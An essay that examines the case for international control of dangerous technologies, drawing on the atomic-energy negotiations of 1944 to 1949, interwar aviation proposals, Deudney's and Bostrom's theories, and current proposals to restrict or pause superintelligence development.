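# Do Radical Technologies Require Radical Institutions? The Case for International Control and the Realist Reply

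## International control, realism and the atomic precedent

Since the first atomic bombs, people have disagreed about how to govern a technology that could destroy or transform the world. Some argue that states must accept far-reaching international control over it. Realists reply that states will always refuse to give up that much power, so trying is at best futile and at worst dangerous.

The argument took shape over atomic energy between 1944 and 1949 and has returned over artificial intelligence. A handful of terms recur in it.

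*International control* means binding international rule over a dangerous technology, either by agreement among states or through an agency with powers of inspection, ownership or enforcement. A strong form would be a United Nations body that owned every uranium mine in the world, which the United States government came close to proposing in 1946. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was a weak form. It prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but had no means of enforcement, as Summerscales (2026) points out in *The Race to Nonproliferation*.

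In the *status quo*, each state develops the technology under its own authority. In 1945 the United States was building bombs under American law while the Soviet Union ran its own secret project, and neither government answered to anyone else.

*Realism* is the view that power and national interest govern international politics, with no authority above states. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which examines the atomic plans with AI in mind, adds that realists favour policies that preserve and strengthen their own state relative to others. James Byrnes, soon to become American Secretary of State, reasoned this way in the spring of 1945. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control*, he wanted the United States to press ahead alone with atomic research and production and to use its monopoly to make the Soviet Union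 more manageable.

Realists start from *anarchy*, which in this field means the absence of a government over states, not disorder. Neighbours who quarrel over a fence can go to a court with power over both, but great powers have no such court. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council can punish a state only if none of its five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, in 1946) objects, so each of the five can veto its own punishment. Much of the atomic negotiation was about this veto.

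Under anarchy, a state that arms for its own safety makes others less safe, and they respond. This *security dilemma* can arise even when no state is an aggressor. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, described an example to President Truman in September 1945. The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* quotes his warning that Soviet suspicion of American motives would grow if the United States negotiated with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip". He expected this to lead to a secret arms race.

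*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A system that outdid the best human physicists, programmers, military planners and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a program that can only play chess would not, even if it beat every grandmaster.

### Proposals of 1944 and 1945

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, took the problem to heads of government a year before anyone had tested a bomb. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to have the United States tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on control. He set out his reasons in a memorandum for Roosevelt, which the Nuclear Museum dates to 3 July 1944. Atomic Archive's *Open Letter to the United Nations* reproduces a passage from the memorandum in which Bohr warned that, without an agreement, "a perpetual menace to human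 security" might outweigh any temporary advantage, however great.

Bohr asked for a complete exchange of information, some guarantee of common security, and cooperation among scientists. He argued mainly that a plan was needed, without explaining how control would operate. As Zaidi and Dafoe note, he gave no specifics on stages, verification, raw materials or the disposal of existing plants and weapons. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of informing the world with a view to international control. Their agreement, reproduced by Atomic Archive as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

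Vannevar Bush, who headed the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, suspected that Roosevelt meant to hold the bomb jointly with Britain and police the peace with it. He thought this would drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary efforts to build its own. At the end of September 1944, he and James Conant, another senior science administrator, wrote an alternative for Stimson. Under their plan, all countries would exchange scientific information and withhold only manufacturing and military details. Inspectors from an international organisation would have unimpeded access to every atomic laboratory, industrial plant and military facility in the world.

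The case for acting early depended on how long the American lead would last. Bush and Conant thought the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, said twenty. The Soviet Union had one a little under five years after the memorandum. Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

By November 1945 the bomb was public knowledge and Byrnes, now Secretary of State, needed a policy for a meeting with the British and Canadian prime ministers. Bush gave him one built on stages:

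1. A United Nations agency would spread scientific information, and all nations would open their research laboratories to foreign scientists.
2. Nations would exchange practical knowledge about raw materials and industrial uses, while a United Nations inspection system came into operation to guard against cheating.
3. All nations would commit themselves to peaceful uses only, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful purposes.

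Each stage would begin only if the one before it had gone well. Byrnes asked what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves tentatively suggested that the country keep making the explosive material but announce, at a suitable point, that it would store the material in bars instead of assembling it into weapons. It would invite inspectors to check this once a workable system existed. The United States would lose only the ability to use that material without a period of preparation.

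The three governments adopted the substance of Bush's plan in a joint declaration on 15 November. In December, Byrnes took the State Department's version, the Cohen-Pasvolsky Plan, to Moscow. It loosened the plan by allowing a later stage to start before an earlier one was complete. At Moscow, the Soviet government agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, on condition that it answer to the Security Council in matters affecting security. The General Assembly created the Commission on 24 January 1946.

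### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

The United States now needed a detailed proposal for the Commission. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee responsible, which handed the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, head of a large public power authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was the only atomic physicist among them. Their March 1946 text, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and was the most detailed American scheme of the period.

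The consultants began with the common idea of a ban on atomic weapons backed by inspection, but abandoned it. The first difficulty was that peaceful and military work are the same for most of the route from ore to bomb, so an inspector in a lawful plant must detect a change of purpose. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates the explosive kind of uranium, would need 300 inspectors to check people as well as instruments and accounts. An agency that only policed would also fail to attract able people and would fall behind the science, and inspectors cannot search intelligently for a factory if they don't know how it works. Finally, they thought national rivalry would wreck the arrangement. The security dilemma would persist even among states that had all signed the treaty, because one nation's suspicion of another's good faith is a strong incentive to start a secret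 programme.

So they proposed to take the dangerous activities out of national control. An Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would mine and refine the ore, run the plants that made fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and hold a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Nations and private firms would do most other research, produce medical and industrial isotopes, and in time run power stations, all under licence and using material leased from the Authority.

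Banning states from mining uranium would make inspection easier, because any national uranium mine would be a violation and inspectors would not have to judge the miners' intentions. The Authority would also do research and run its own plants, which would attract good scientists and keep it up to date on new methods of cheating.

Barnard and colleagues also planned for the possibility that control would fail. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries in a strategic balance. A government that seized the plants on its soil would reveal its intentions, and other states could respond with the plants within their own reach. During the transition the United States would keep its existing facilities. The plan required it to stop making bombs at some stage, though not necessarily at the outset, and the consultants left the timing to later negotiation. Acheson's committee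 estimated that disclosing the secrets needed for the opening talks might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year out of five.

Two of the consultants' technical assumptions were wrong. They believed that the Authority could "denature" fissionable material so that it would run a reactor but not make a bomb, which Zaidi and Dafoe say is not technically possible. They also thought uranium was scarce enough to control at the mine, but Summerscales writes that by the 1950s prospectors had found it to be more abundant than the consultants assumed. A scheme that looked sound in 1946 would therefore have needed heavy revision within about a decade, although the consultants had insisted that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move.

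### The Baruch Plan and the Gromyko Plan

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to earlier presidents, to represent the United States on the Commission. Baruch presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946, in a speech that opened with a choice between world peace and world destruction. He kept the Authority and most of its functions. His main additions concerned enforcement, which the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had deliberately left out.

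*The Baruch Plan* (1946), available from Atomic Archive, lists five offences for which nations should fix penalties in advance: illegal possession or use of a bomb, illegal possession or separation of material suitable for one, seizure of the Authority's property, wilful interference with its work, and dangerous projects without its licence. The plan called for "immediate, swift, and sure" punishment and would have barred the great powers from using their veto to protect a violator. Baruch justified this on the grounds that the Security Council would have little time for debate. Once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a state that seized one might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

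Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its existing ones under the terms of the treaty only after nations had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set up the punishments. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Baruch insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, before the United States had revealed anything comparable, and that he moved mining and refining from the Authority to private industry. Baruch was less definite about mining in his speech, where he proposed to bring uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion" and let the form of control vary with the deposit.

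Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with the opposite order, proposing to outlaw atomic weapons first (Gromyko, 1946, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*). States would promise not to make or use them and would destroy existing stocks within three months. They would have six months to pass their own laws with severe penalties for violations, according to a press report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. One committee under the Security Council would organise the exchange of atomic information, another would see that states kept the agreement, and the veto would apply to all of it. Only the United States had any bombs, so the obligation to destroy stocks fell on it alone.

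### The vote and the Soviet test

On 30 December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report built on Baruch's principles, none opposed it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Contemporary sources clearly place the vote in the Atomic Energy Commission, not in the Security Council as Zaidi and Dafoe have it. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported the vote that day for the New York Herald Tribune and named all twelve members. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent the same evening, gives the same count. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* gives the date as 31 December, the date of the letter that carried the report to the Security Council.

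Kihss described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement, but the Australian cable suggests a wider gap. Although Gromyko conceded that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, he also objected that the report did not place control firmly within the Security Council system, and he still wanted a decision to prohibit the weapons as the first step.

The abstentions were enough to stop the plan because the Commission could only recommend a treaty, the treaty would be useless without a Soviet signature, and the report went next to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the United States Congress, the Council sent the problem back to the Commission in March 1947, the Commission admitted a stalemate in its third report in May 1948, and the talks ended in November 1949.

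By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. The test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. The number of nuclear weapons in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. In 1957 states founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, a distant descendant of the Authority. It inspects and regulates, but it has never owned mines and plants, and the 1946 design depended on such ownership.

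### How far AI resembles atomic energy

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the atomic case because governments recognised the technology's power as soon as they learned of it, were deeply uncertain about its effects, and had to make policy during an arms race while the science was changing quickly. Many people, including senior officials, thought it threatened human existence. It also promised cheap power and new medicines, so a simple ban looked wasteful. The debate over AI has parallels to all of these conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe warn, however, that this is a single case, that one large shock might have changed its outcome, and that how people reasoned at the time is better evidence than the outcome.

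Their list of differences is longer. Governments paid for and controlled atomic technology in its first decades, whereas private companies lead the development of AI and are likely to continue it whatever governments do. AI is also already used across the world economy. In 1946, the consultants could name the main American sites that an international body would have to take over (Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos), and almost no ordinary business depended on them. An equivalent body for AI would have to intervene in firms with customers all over the world.

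The danger of AI is also harder to see than that of nuclear weapons. Hiroshima made clear what a bomb does to a city, but the accident risks of AI can seem subtle or fantastic, and may cause no comparable harm before they need to be governed. AI accidents may also be harder to prevent, because AI systems, unlike bombs and reactors, are adaptive and intelligent.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that outsiders can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments more easily than AI work, and that states can control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to industry. This is fair for the later nuclear age but overstates how easy verification would have been in 1946. Summerscales writes that satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling made remote checks possible, and none of these was available when the Acheson-Lilienthal Report was written.

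A few of the differences favour international control of AI. The powers that negotiated in 1946 knew little about each other and had incompatible economic systems. Writing in March 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought those powers' relations were much closer to a zero-sum contest than relations between the great powers of 2021. Readers now would probably dispute that comparison more than anything else on their list.

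The difference most relevant to realism is in strategic value. Once a state can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, which strategists call a secure second-strike capability, more warheads add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau of this kind for AI. If they are right, a leading government always has more to gain by continuing to develop AI, while its rivals can never be sure they have enough.

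## The case that existing institutions are not enough

A government that always has more to gain by pushing a technology further has little reason to stop by itself. Advocates of international control start from this problem. At its strongest, their argument runs:

1. The technology can do irreversible harm on a world scale.
2. No state can keep it to itself for long.
3. Rivalry pushes each state that holds it to take risks with it.
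4. Existing institutions cannot stop states from taking those risks.
5. The status quo is therefore a dangerous policy in its own right, and not a safe default.
6. The remedy must match the danger, so states need institutions as new as the technology.

How destructive a technology is, how fast it spreads and what rivals do with it are questions of fact, and the answers may differ for bombers, atomic bombs and AI. If the answers are as bad as advocates of international control suppose, it is hard to deny that the status quo is dangerous. The final step, that radical new institutions are needed, is more doubtful, because someone can agree that the present order is unsafe and still expect a radical new one to be worse.

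### Control of aviation

The argument is older than the atomic bomb. Zaidi recounts in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021) that British internationalists applied it to aircraft in the 1920s. They believed that aviation was connecting nations through trade and travel but also giving them a terrible weapon, and that nobody could stop its spread. They hoped an international organisation could control it.

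Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, expressed this fear in its best-known form in 1932: "The bomber will always get through." According to *World police for world peace* (2009), he reasoned that the sky was too large for any affordable number of fighters to intercept a raid, and concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own. He spoke favourably of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control, but without much hope.

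*The Shape of Things to Come* (2021), a chapter of Zaidi's book, describes how advocates of international control wanted it to cover civil as well as military aviation because an airline could turn its aircraft into bombers. The atomic consultants of 1946 later faced the same difficulty with uranium, which had both peaceful and military uses. Around the time of the Geneva Disarmament Conference of 1932, some proposed that states hand their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations and keep only light aircraft. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021), a short essay on the book, adds that the League was to run its own airline and use its own air force to enforce international law.

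Governments took up a milder version. At Geneva in February 1933, Anthony Eden presented British proposals to abolish military aviation and control civil aviation, and warned of tragedy if air development went unregulated. The press report *Regulation of Aviation* gives the American reply that the country's geographical position made such control neither feasible nor desirable. A trace of the idea survives in Article 45 of the United Nations Charter, but the United Nations never formed an air force.

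This history counts against the argument, because states rejected control and civilisation survived, even though the bombing of the Second World War was as terrible as many had feared. Today's regulator, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets standards but owns no airline. An advocate can fairly answer that aircraft with ordinary bombs could never have done irreversible harm worldwide, so the argument should not have been applied to them. But serious people at the time were sure that it did apply, which is a reason for some caution when others are equally sure about a later technology.

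### Bohr and Stimson

Atomic weapons fitted the argument much better. Bohr (1950), in *Bohr Letter to UN*, quoted his wartime memoranda at length. In July 1944 he had written that the new weapon would "completely change all future conditions of warfare". In March 1945 he explained that no country's lead could last, because scientists would probably soon find simpler ways to produce the explosive material, and any nation with great industrial resources might then "command powers of destruction surpassing all previous imagination".

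In 1945 he proposed correspondingly strong measures. Every country would have full access to scientific discoveries, and every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, would be open to international control. A standing committee of experts would follow new developments and recommend changes to the controls.

Bohr also thought that facing a common threat would give governments a rare chance to overcome their differences. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly argue that radical cooperation over any technology that threatens human existence becomes more feasible when failure would be terrible and most of those involved have the same long-term interests. The atomic talks had failed by 1950, but Bohr still held that civilisation could not survive without "a radical adjustment of international relationship". By then he put openness between nations ahead of any new authority.

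Stimson reached much the same conclusion as Secretary of War. In May 1945, according to the Department of Energy, he told the committee advising on the bomb to regard it "as a revolutionary change in the relations of man to the universe". In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) argued that the bomb was "too revolutionary and dangerous to fit into the old concepts". If it were merely a more devastating weapon, he thought, the United States could rely on secrecy, military superiority and the caution of other states, as it had with poison gas.

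Stimson also argued that the length of the American lead, whether four years or twenty, mattered less than whether the Soviet Union would be a willing partner once it had a bomb. Approaching Moscow early meant gambling on Soviet good faith and perhaps giving the Soviet Union a bomb a little sooner. He judged the alternative riskier, since he wanted an agreement that would save civilisation "not for five or for twenty years, but forever".

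Stimson's remedy was modest. The United States, with British backing, would go directly to the Soviet Union and offer to stop making and improving atomic bombs if the Soviets and the British did the same. It would impound its existing bombs, and all three countries would promise never to use one in war unless all three agreed. France, China and the United Nations would come in later, because Stimson believed the Soviet government would not take seriously a scheme that came out of a debate among many small nations. The memorandum had no plan for inspectors or for ownership by an international agency. By the Department of Energy's account, Truman's Cabinet received even this plan without enthusiasm and talked mostly about whether to share information.

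Bohr and Stimson agreed about the danger, but Bohr wanted international control over all major industry, while Stimson wanted a pact between three governments. People who accept that the old arrangements have failed can still disagree widely about what should replace them.

### Deudney on anarchy and hierarchy

The political scientist Daniel Deudney offered a theory of what should replace existing institutions in *Bounding Power* (2007). He draws on a republican tradition that runs from the ancient city-states to the founders of the United States. In this tradition, people's security is threatened by one another under anarchy and by their rulers under hierarchy.

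How much anarchy people can survive depends on how much damage they can do to each other, and how quickly. Deudney calls this capacity for mutual harm "violence interdependence". When armies were slow and weapons weak, separate communities could live side by side without a common government. As weapons improved, the area that needed one grew, first to the size of the modern state. Nuclear weapons can destroy any country within hours, so Deudney argues that anarchy among states has become as dangerous as anarchy among neighbours.

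He wants states to bind one another so that none can dominate and no ruler stands above them all, an arrangement he calls negarchy. He does not call for a single world state, because that would replace one threat with the other. His main historical example of negarchy is the American union between 1787 and 1861, whose members gave up the power to make war on each other without creating a strong central government.

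Deudney's theory improves on the simple argument by specifying what a remedy must avoid as well as what it must achieve. His example, the early United States, is less reassuring, since that union collapsed into civil war. The theory also explains why states need mutual restraint better than it explains how rivals who distrust each other would establish it.

Deudney has since extended his approach to AI in an essay with Devanshu Singh (2024). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the essay among works on the possibility that whoever builds superintelligence first could take over the world. The paper argues that this possibility could itself set off an intense security dilemma.

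### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general form of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

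Nuclear weapons were grey because they are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might have closed every physics department, but someone would still have worked out the secret or leaked it. Governments could then have confiscated glass and batteries, searched homes and paid informants, but many cities would probably still have been destroyed.

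His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. He defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
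- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom chooses a threshold below extinction because he thinks disasters of this size would already justify drastic measures. He distinguishes four ways the world could be vulnerable.

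| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | The bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so | Nuclear arsenals that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Global governance strong enough to restrain states |
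| 2b | Very many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Global governance that makes every state do its part |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, so even well-coordinated people would go ahead | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | More caution and better assessment of risk |

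A race to superintelligence could be a vulnerability of type 2a. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. A coordinated group of states could avoid that choice. But if everyone wrongly believed that the system was safe, the case would be closer to type 0, and an international authority would make the same mistake as a single government. Proposals for international control of AI therefore need a good way to judge safety as well as to stop races.

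Bostrom argues that giving up dangerous research and changing people's motives would both offer only limited protection. A general solution would need much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance between them. Better policing alone would not help much with type 2a vulnerabilities, and could make them worse, because the bloodiest wars have relied on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

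He also doubts that states can safely wait for a clear warning. During the Cold War all sides accepted that nuclear war was a real danger. Getting rid of most nuclear weapons would have reduced the risk and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. States also need time to negotiate an agreement and build its institutions, and they may not have much once a new technology emerges. This strongly supports the claim that existing institutions cannot be relied on, but it also makes it harder to believe that the same states would set up a far more demanding arrangement.

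Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Adding up the yearly risk

Even a small danger becomes large if it lasts long enough. Suppose that under the status quo a world-scale disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of avoiding one for *n* years is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 40% over 50 years and 63% over 100, and it approaches certainty over time. A policy that looks safe in any one year can therefore be a very bad one for a civilisation that hopes to last.

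The calculation depends heavily on the yearly risk staying the same. In the next table, every case starts with a 1% risk in the first year, and the cases differ only in how quickly that risk declines.

| Change in the yearly risk | Total risk over 50 years | Over 100 years | Over all future years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 63.4% | 100% |
| Falls by 1% a year | 32.7% | 47.1% | 63.3% |
| Falls by 5% a year | 16.9% | 18.1% | 18.2% |

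If the annual risk starts at 1% and falls by 5% a year, it is 0.95% in the second year and halves every 13 or 14 years. The cumulative risk then never exceeds about 18%, however long civilisation lasts. That is still appalling, but disaster is no longer inevitable. The long-run argument therefore works only if the status quo does not improve, or improves very slowly.

The nuclear record does not settle which assumption is right. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. An even chance of war over 45 years is a risk of about 1.5% a year. He also notes that the international security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller believe the probability of nuclear war was always very low.

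The danger also changed over time. Strategists widely believe that relations between the superpowers became more stable by the mid-1960s, when each had a reasonably secure second-strike capability. Missile submarines were especially important because an attacker could not expect to find and destroy them all. The superpowers achieved this stability without international control. However, Bostrom warns that advances in remote sensing, drones and AI now threaten to undermine deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals.

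With AI systems becoming more capable every year, a rising risk seems at least as plausible as a falling one. These percentages are most useful for showing what someone has to believe about the future of the status quo for the long-run argument to succeed, and none of them is a measurement.

### What the AI proposals ask for

Current proposals for AI share much of the reasoning of 1945, but they differ enormously in how much they ask states to give up.

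In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The Statement names no institution to enforce the prohibition, so people with very different plans can sign. One signatory's 2026 post, *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, proposes only that the United States and China limit the electrical capacity of new data centres. Other countries could join and be allowed to build more. This would delay superintelligence without creating a world authority over research.

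In 2026 William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposed a more temporary measure, in which the United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when AI reached a certain threshold. The threshold would mark the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. A panel of experts would use technical and economic measures to help judge when AI had reached it. During the pause, a convention would draft treaties on AI, new weapons, space resources, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital beings. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates.

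MacAskill expects the United States to still be "calling the shots", and says that giving other countries more power would be much less politically feasible. He acknowledges that the League of Nations and the United Nations were fairly toothless, but points to treaties with narrower aims that have done better, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Chemical Weapons Convention. These successes may count against his plan as much as for it, because his convention would have to deal with a dozen enormous subjects in a month. The plan also works only if the leading country is more than a month ahead.

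*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, is much more ambitious. It aims to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years, first through national laws and then through an international system strong enough to withstand rivalry between states. Only after that would humanity try to develop transformative AI under control. Miotti, who co-wrote it, had already made a similar case in *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which called for a multinational consortium on advanced AI and a global cap on computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more detailed. It includes a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research.

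MacAskill has also explored a different approach, having states build advanced AI together. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he tentatively prefers such a project to the other feasible options. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.) He thinks it would be more feasible than a project led by the United Nations, but less legitimate and less likely to include China. Of these plans, his is the closest to the Atomic Development Authority, which was also meant to do the dangerous work itself.

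Some people accept that national rules are inadequate but want much less than the proposals above. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue that national regulation may not protect even the country that adopts it, because AI products, accidents and misuse all cross borders. They also expect competition between states to discourage adequate regulation. Yet the institutions they consider are a scientific commission, a body to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to widen access to AI, and a joint project on safety research. Most of these have close precedents in existing organisations.

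### Would a new order be safer?

Lilienthal, who had led the consultants of 1946, later rejected the idea that the remedy must match the danger. Zaidi relates that in a series of lectures at Princeton in February 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, Lilienthal said he and others had assumed that such a colossal new force required an equally sweeping answer. They had sought a total settlement "because nothing short of this would answer the tremendous threat". He now called this assumption a myth, and said that atomic energy had never been a single problem with a single solution.

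Zaidi thinks Lilienthal made the earlier proposals sound more uniform than they were, but Lilienthal's criticism of their reasoning is right. A greater danger makes a successful remedy more valuable, but it isn't evidence that a large remedy will succeed or that several small ones will fail.

A comparison has to include the risks of the new order and of the attempt to create it. Suppose a world authority would cut the yearly risk of disaster from 1% to 0.2%, or about 18% over a century. If the yearly risk would otherwise have stayed at 1%, the authority would be worth having even if the attempt to create it carried a 50% chance of an equally bad outcome. But if the risk would have started at 1% and fallen by 5% a year under the status quo, the total over the century would also have been about 18%. The authority would then bring no benefit over that period, and any risk in creating it would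 be a net loss.

One such risk is that the authority itself becomes tyrannical. Bostrom warns that if a pernicious ideology or a special interest captured a world government, there might be no independent country left to demonstrate a better way of living, and the regime might never allow anyone to try one. This would be one of the irreversible harms described in the first premise of the argument for control.

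In Bostrom's most extreme illustration of policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious behaviour, and officers respond. He estimates that this would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He suggests that states could build such a system and leave most of it unused until an emergency, but concedes that this would be a kind of "turnkey totalitarianism".

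Earlier advocates of international control often worried little about giving a world body overwhelming force. Zaidi finds that they wanted an international air police and, after 1945, wanted to arm it with atomic bombs. They described its attacks as law enforcement, not war. But unless something else restrained it, a body with that power could also bomb countries that had merely displeased it.

Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent parties to consent before anyone uses the surveillance system, and could limit what each official sees. He adds that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a more dangerous project in a crisis. These hopes are reasonable, but he admits that it's unclear how likely the safeguards are to work. His point about crises holds only if governments would otherwise build something worse.

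For AI, the objection depends on how many people could build a dangerous system. If only a few companies and governments could, inspectors could watch large data centres and the chip supply and leave ordinary people alone. But the number may grow. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that costs a billion dollars to train would cost a million six years later. A control regime that began with a handful of companies would eventually have to cover many more people or rely on improved defences.

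The most modest plans are the least exposed to this objection. A month's pause or a cap on data centres would give nobody the means to rule the world, though neither would remove the danger for long. Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures in the areas of greatest risk, such as closer monitoring of biological laboratories, but warns that they protect against only some of the possible disasters.

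He says his conclusion is a reason for stronger policing and global governance, but one that other considerations might outweigh. He also says his hypothesis does not require the necessary power to belong to an international institution. A superpower dominant enough to impose its will on everyone else in an emergency would be sufficient. Anyone who prefers international control to domination by a superpower needs a further argument, about legitimacy or about which is more likely to abuse its power.

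## The choice between control and catastrophe

Advocates of international control often give governments only two options, control or catastrophe, and leave out every other possibility, including domination by a superpower. This *stark-choice framing* was common in 1946 and is common again in writing about superintelligence. It makes the case for control look simpler than it is, and some people who accepted this framing went on to recommend threats of war.

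### Baruch, the scientists and Einstein

Baruch opened his speech of 14 June 1946 with "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead", "quick" being an old word for the living. He then restated the choice, telling the delegates to elect "World Peace or World Destruction" and to embrace "international cooperation or international disintegration", according to the text at Atomic Archive.

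He also argued that there was no middle course between control and catastrophe. In his view, there was no adequate defence against the bomb, and a treaty that merely outlawed it would fail, as earlier renunciations had failed without guarantees behind them. Fear would not protect anyone either, because terror had never stopped people from using a weapon. This last claim was the most important because it ruled out deterrence, on which the nuclear powers have relied ever since.

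Baruch's plan covered only atomic energy, but his speech went further. Before a country gave up its "winning weapons", he said, it would need a guarantee against biological weapons and gas as well, and perhaps "against war itself". At its fullest, then, the alternative to death he described was the abolition of war. A week later The Spectator (1946) called the speech a necessary link between the first shock of the bomb and the slow work of political control. It added that people already wanted to forget the nightmare, and that "solid information" would serve them better than "emotive noises".

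The atomic scientists had used the framing a few months earlier in *One World or None* (1946), a collection of essays for the general public. The title sums up the argument, but the essays were more varied. The physicist Philip Morrison described what a single bomb would do to New York, while Leo Szilard, another physicist, asked whether an inspection system could avert an arms race, a much narrower question than whether the world must become one.

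Albert Einstein contributed to the book and wrote several essays of his own in favour of world government. In one, published in the *Atlantic* in November 1945, he wrote, "As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable." Yet he did not expect atomic war to end civilisation, even if it killed two-thirds of humanity. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, quotes a later essay in which Einstein proposed inviting the Soviet Union into a world government and, if it refused, setting up "supranational security without them" while still hoping that it would join.

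The best-known recent example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if any group builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and call for an international halt. Other advocates are less absolute. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* calls the status quo "unacceptable" and urges Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to agree on a treaty, but it says reckless competition raises the chances of losing control, which leaves room for measures that lower them.

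### What the argument needs

Reduced to its form, the argument is:

1. Either states accept international control, or catastrophe follows.
2. Catastrophe is unacceptable.
3. So states must accept international control.

The argument has the valid form "A or B; not B; so A". Almost nobody disputes that catastrophe is unacceptable, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the first premise, that control and catastrophe are the only options.

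That premise is hard to assess because both of its terms are vague. It is plausible if "control" includes any agreement that restrains anyone, but then a hotline or a one-month pause would count, and the argument would no longer support a world authority. If "control" means something like the Atomic Development Authority, the argument does support a world authority, but its advocates have to show that every weaker measure would fail. They can easily defend the premise using the broad meaning and then draw a conclusion that requires the narrow one.

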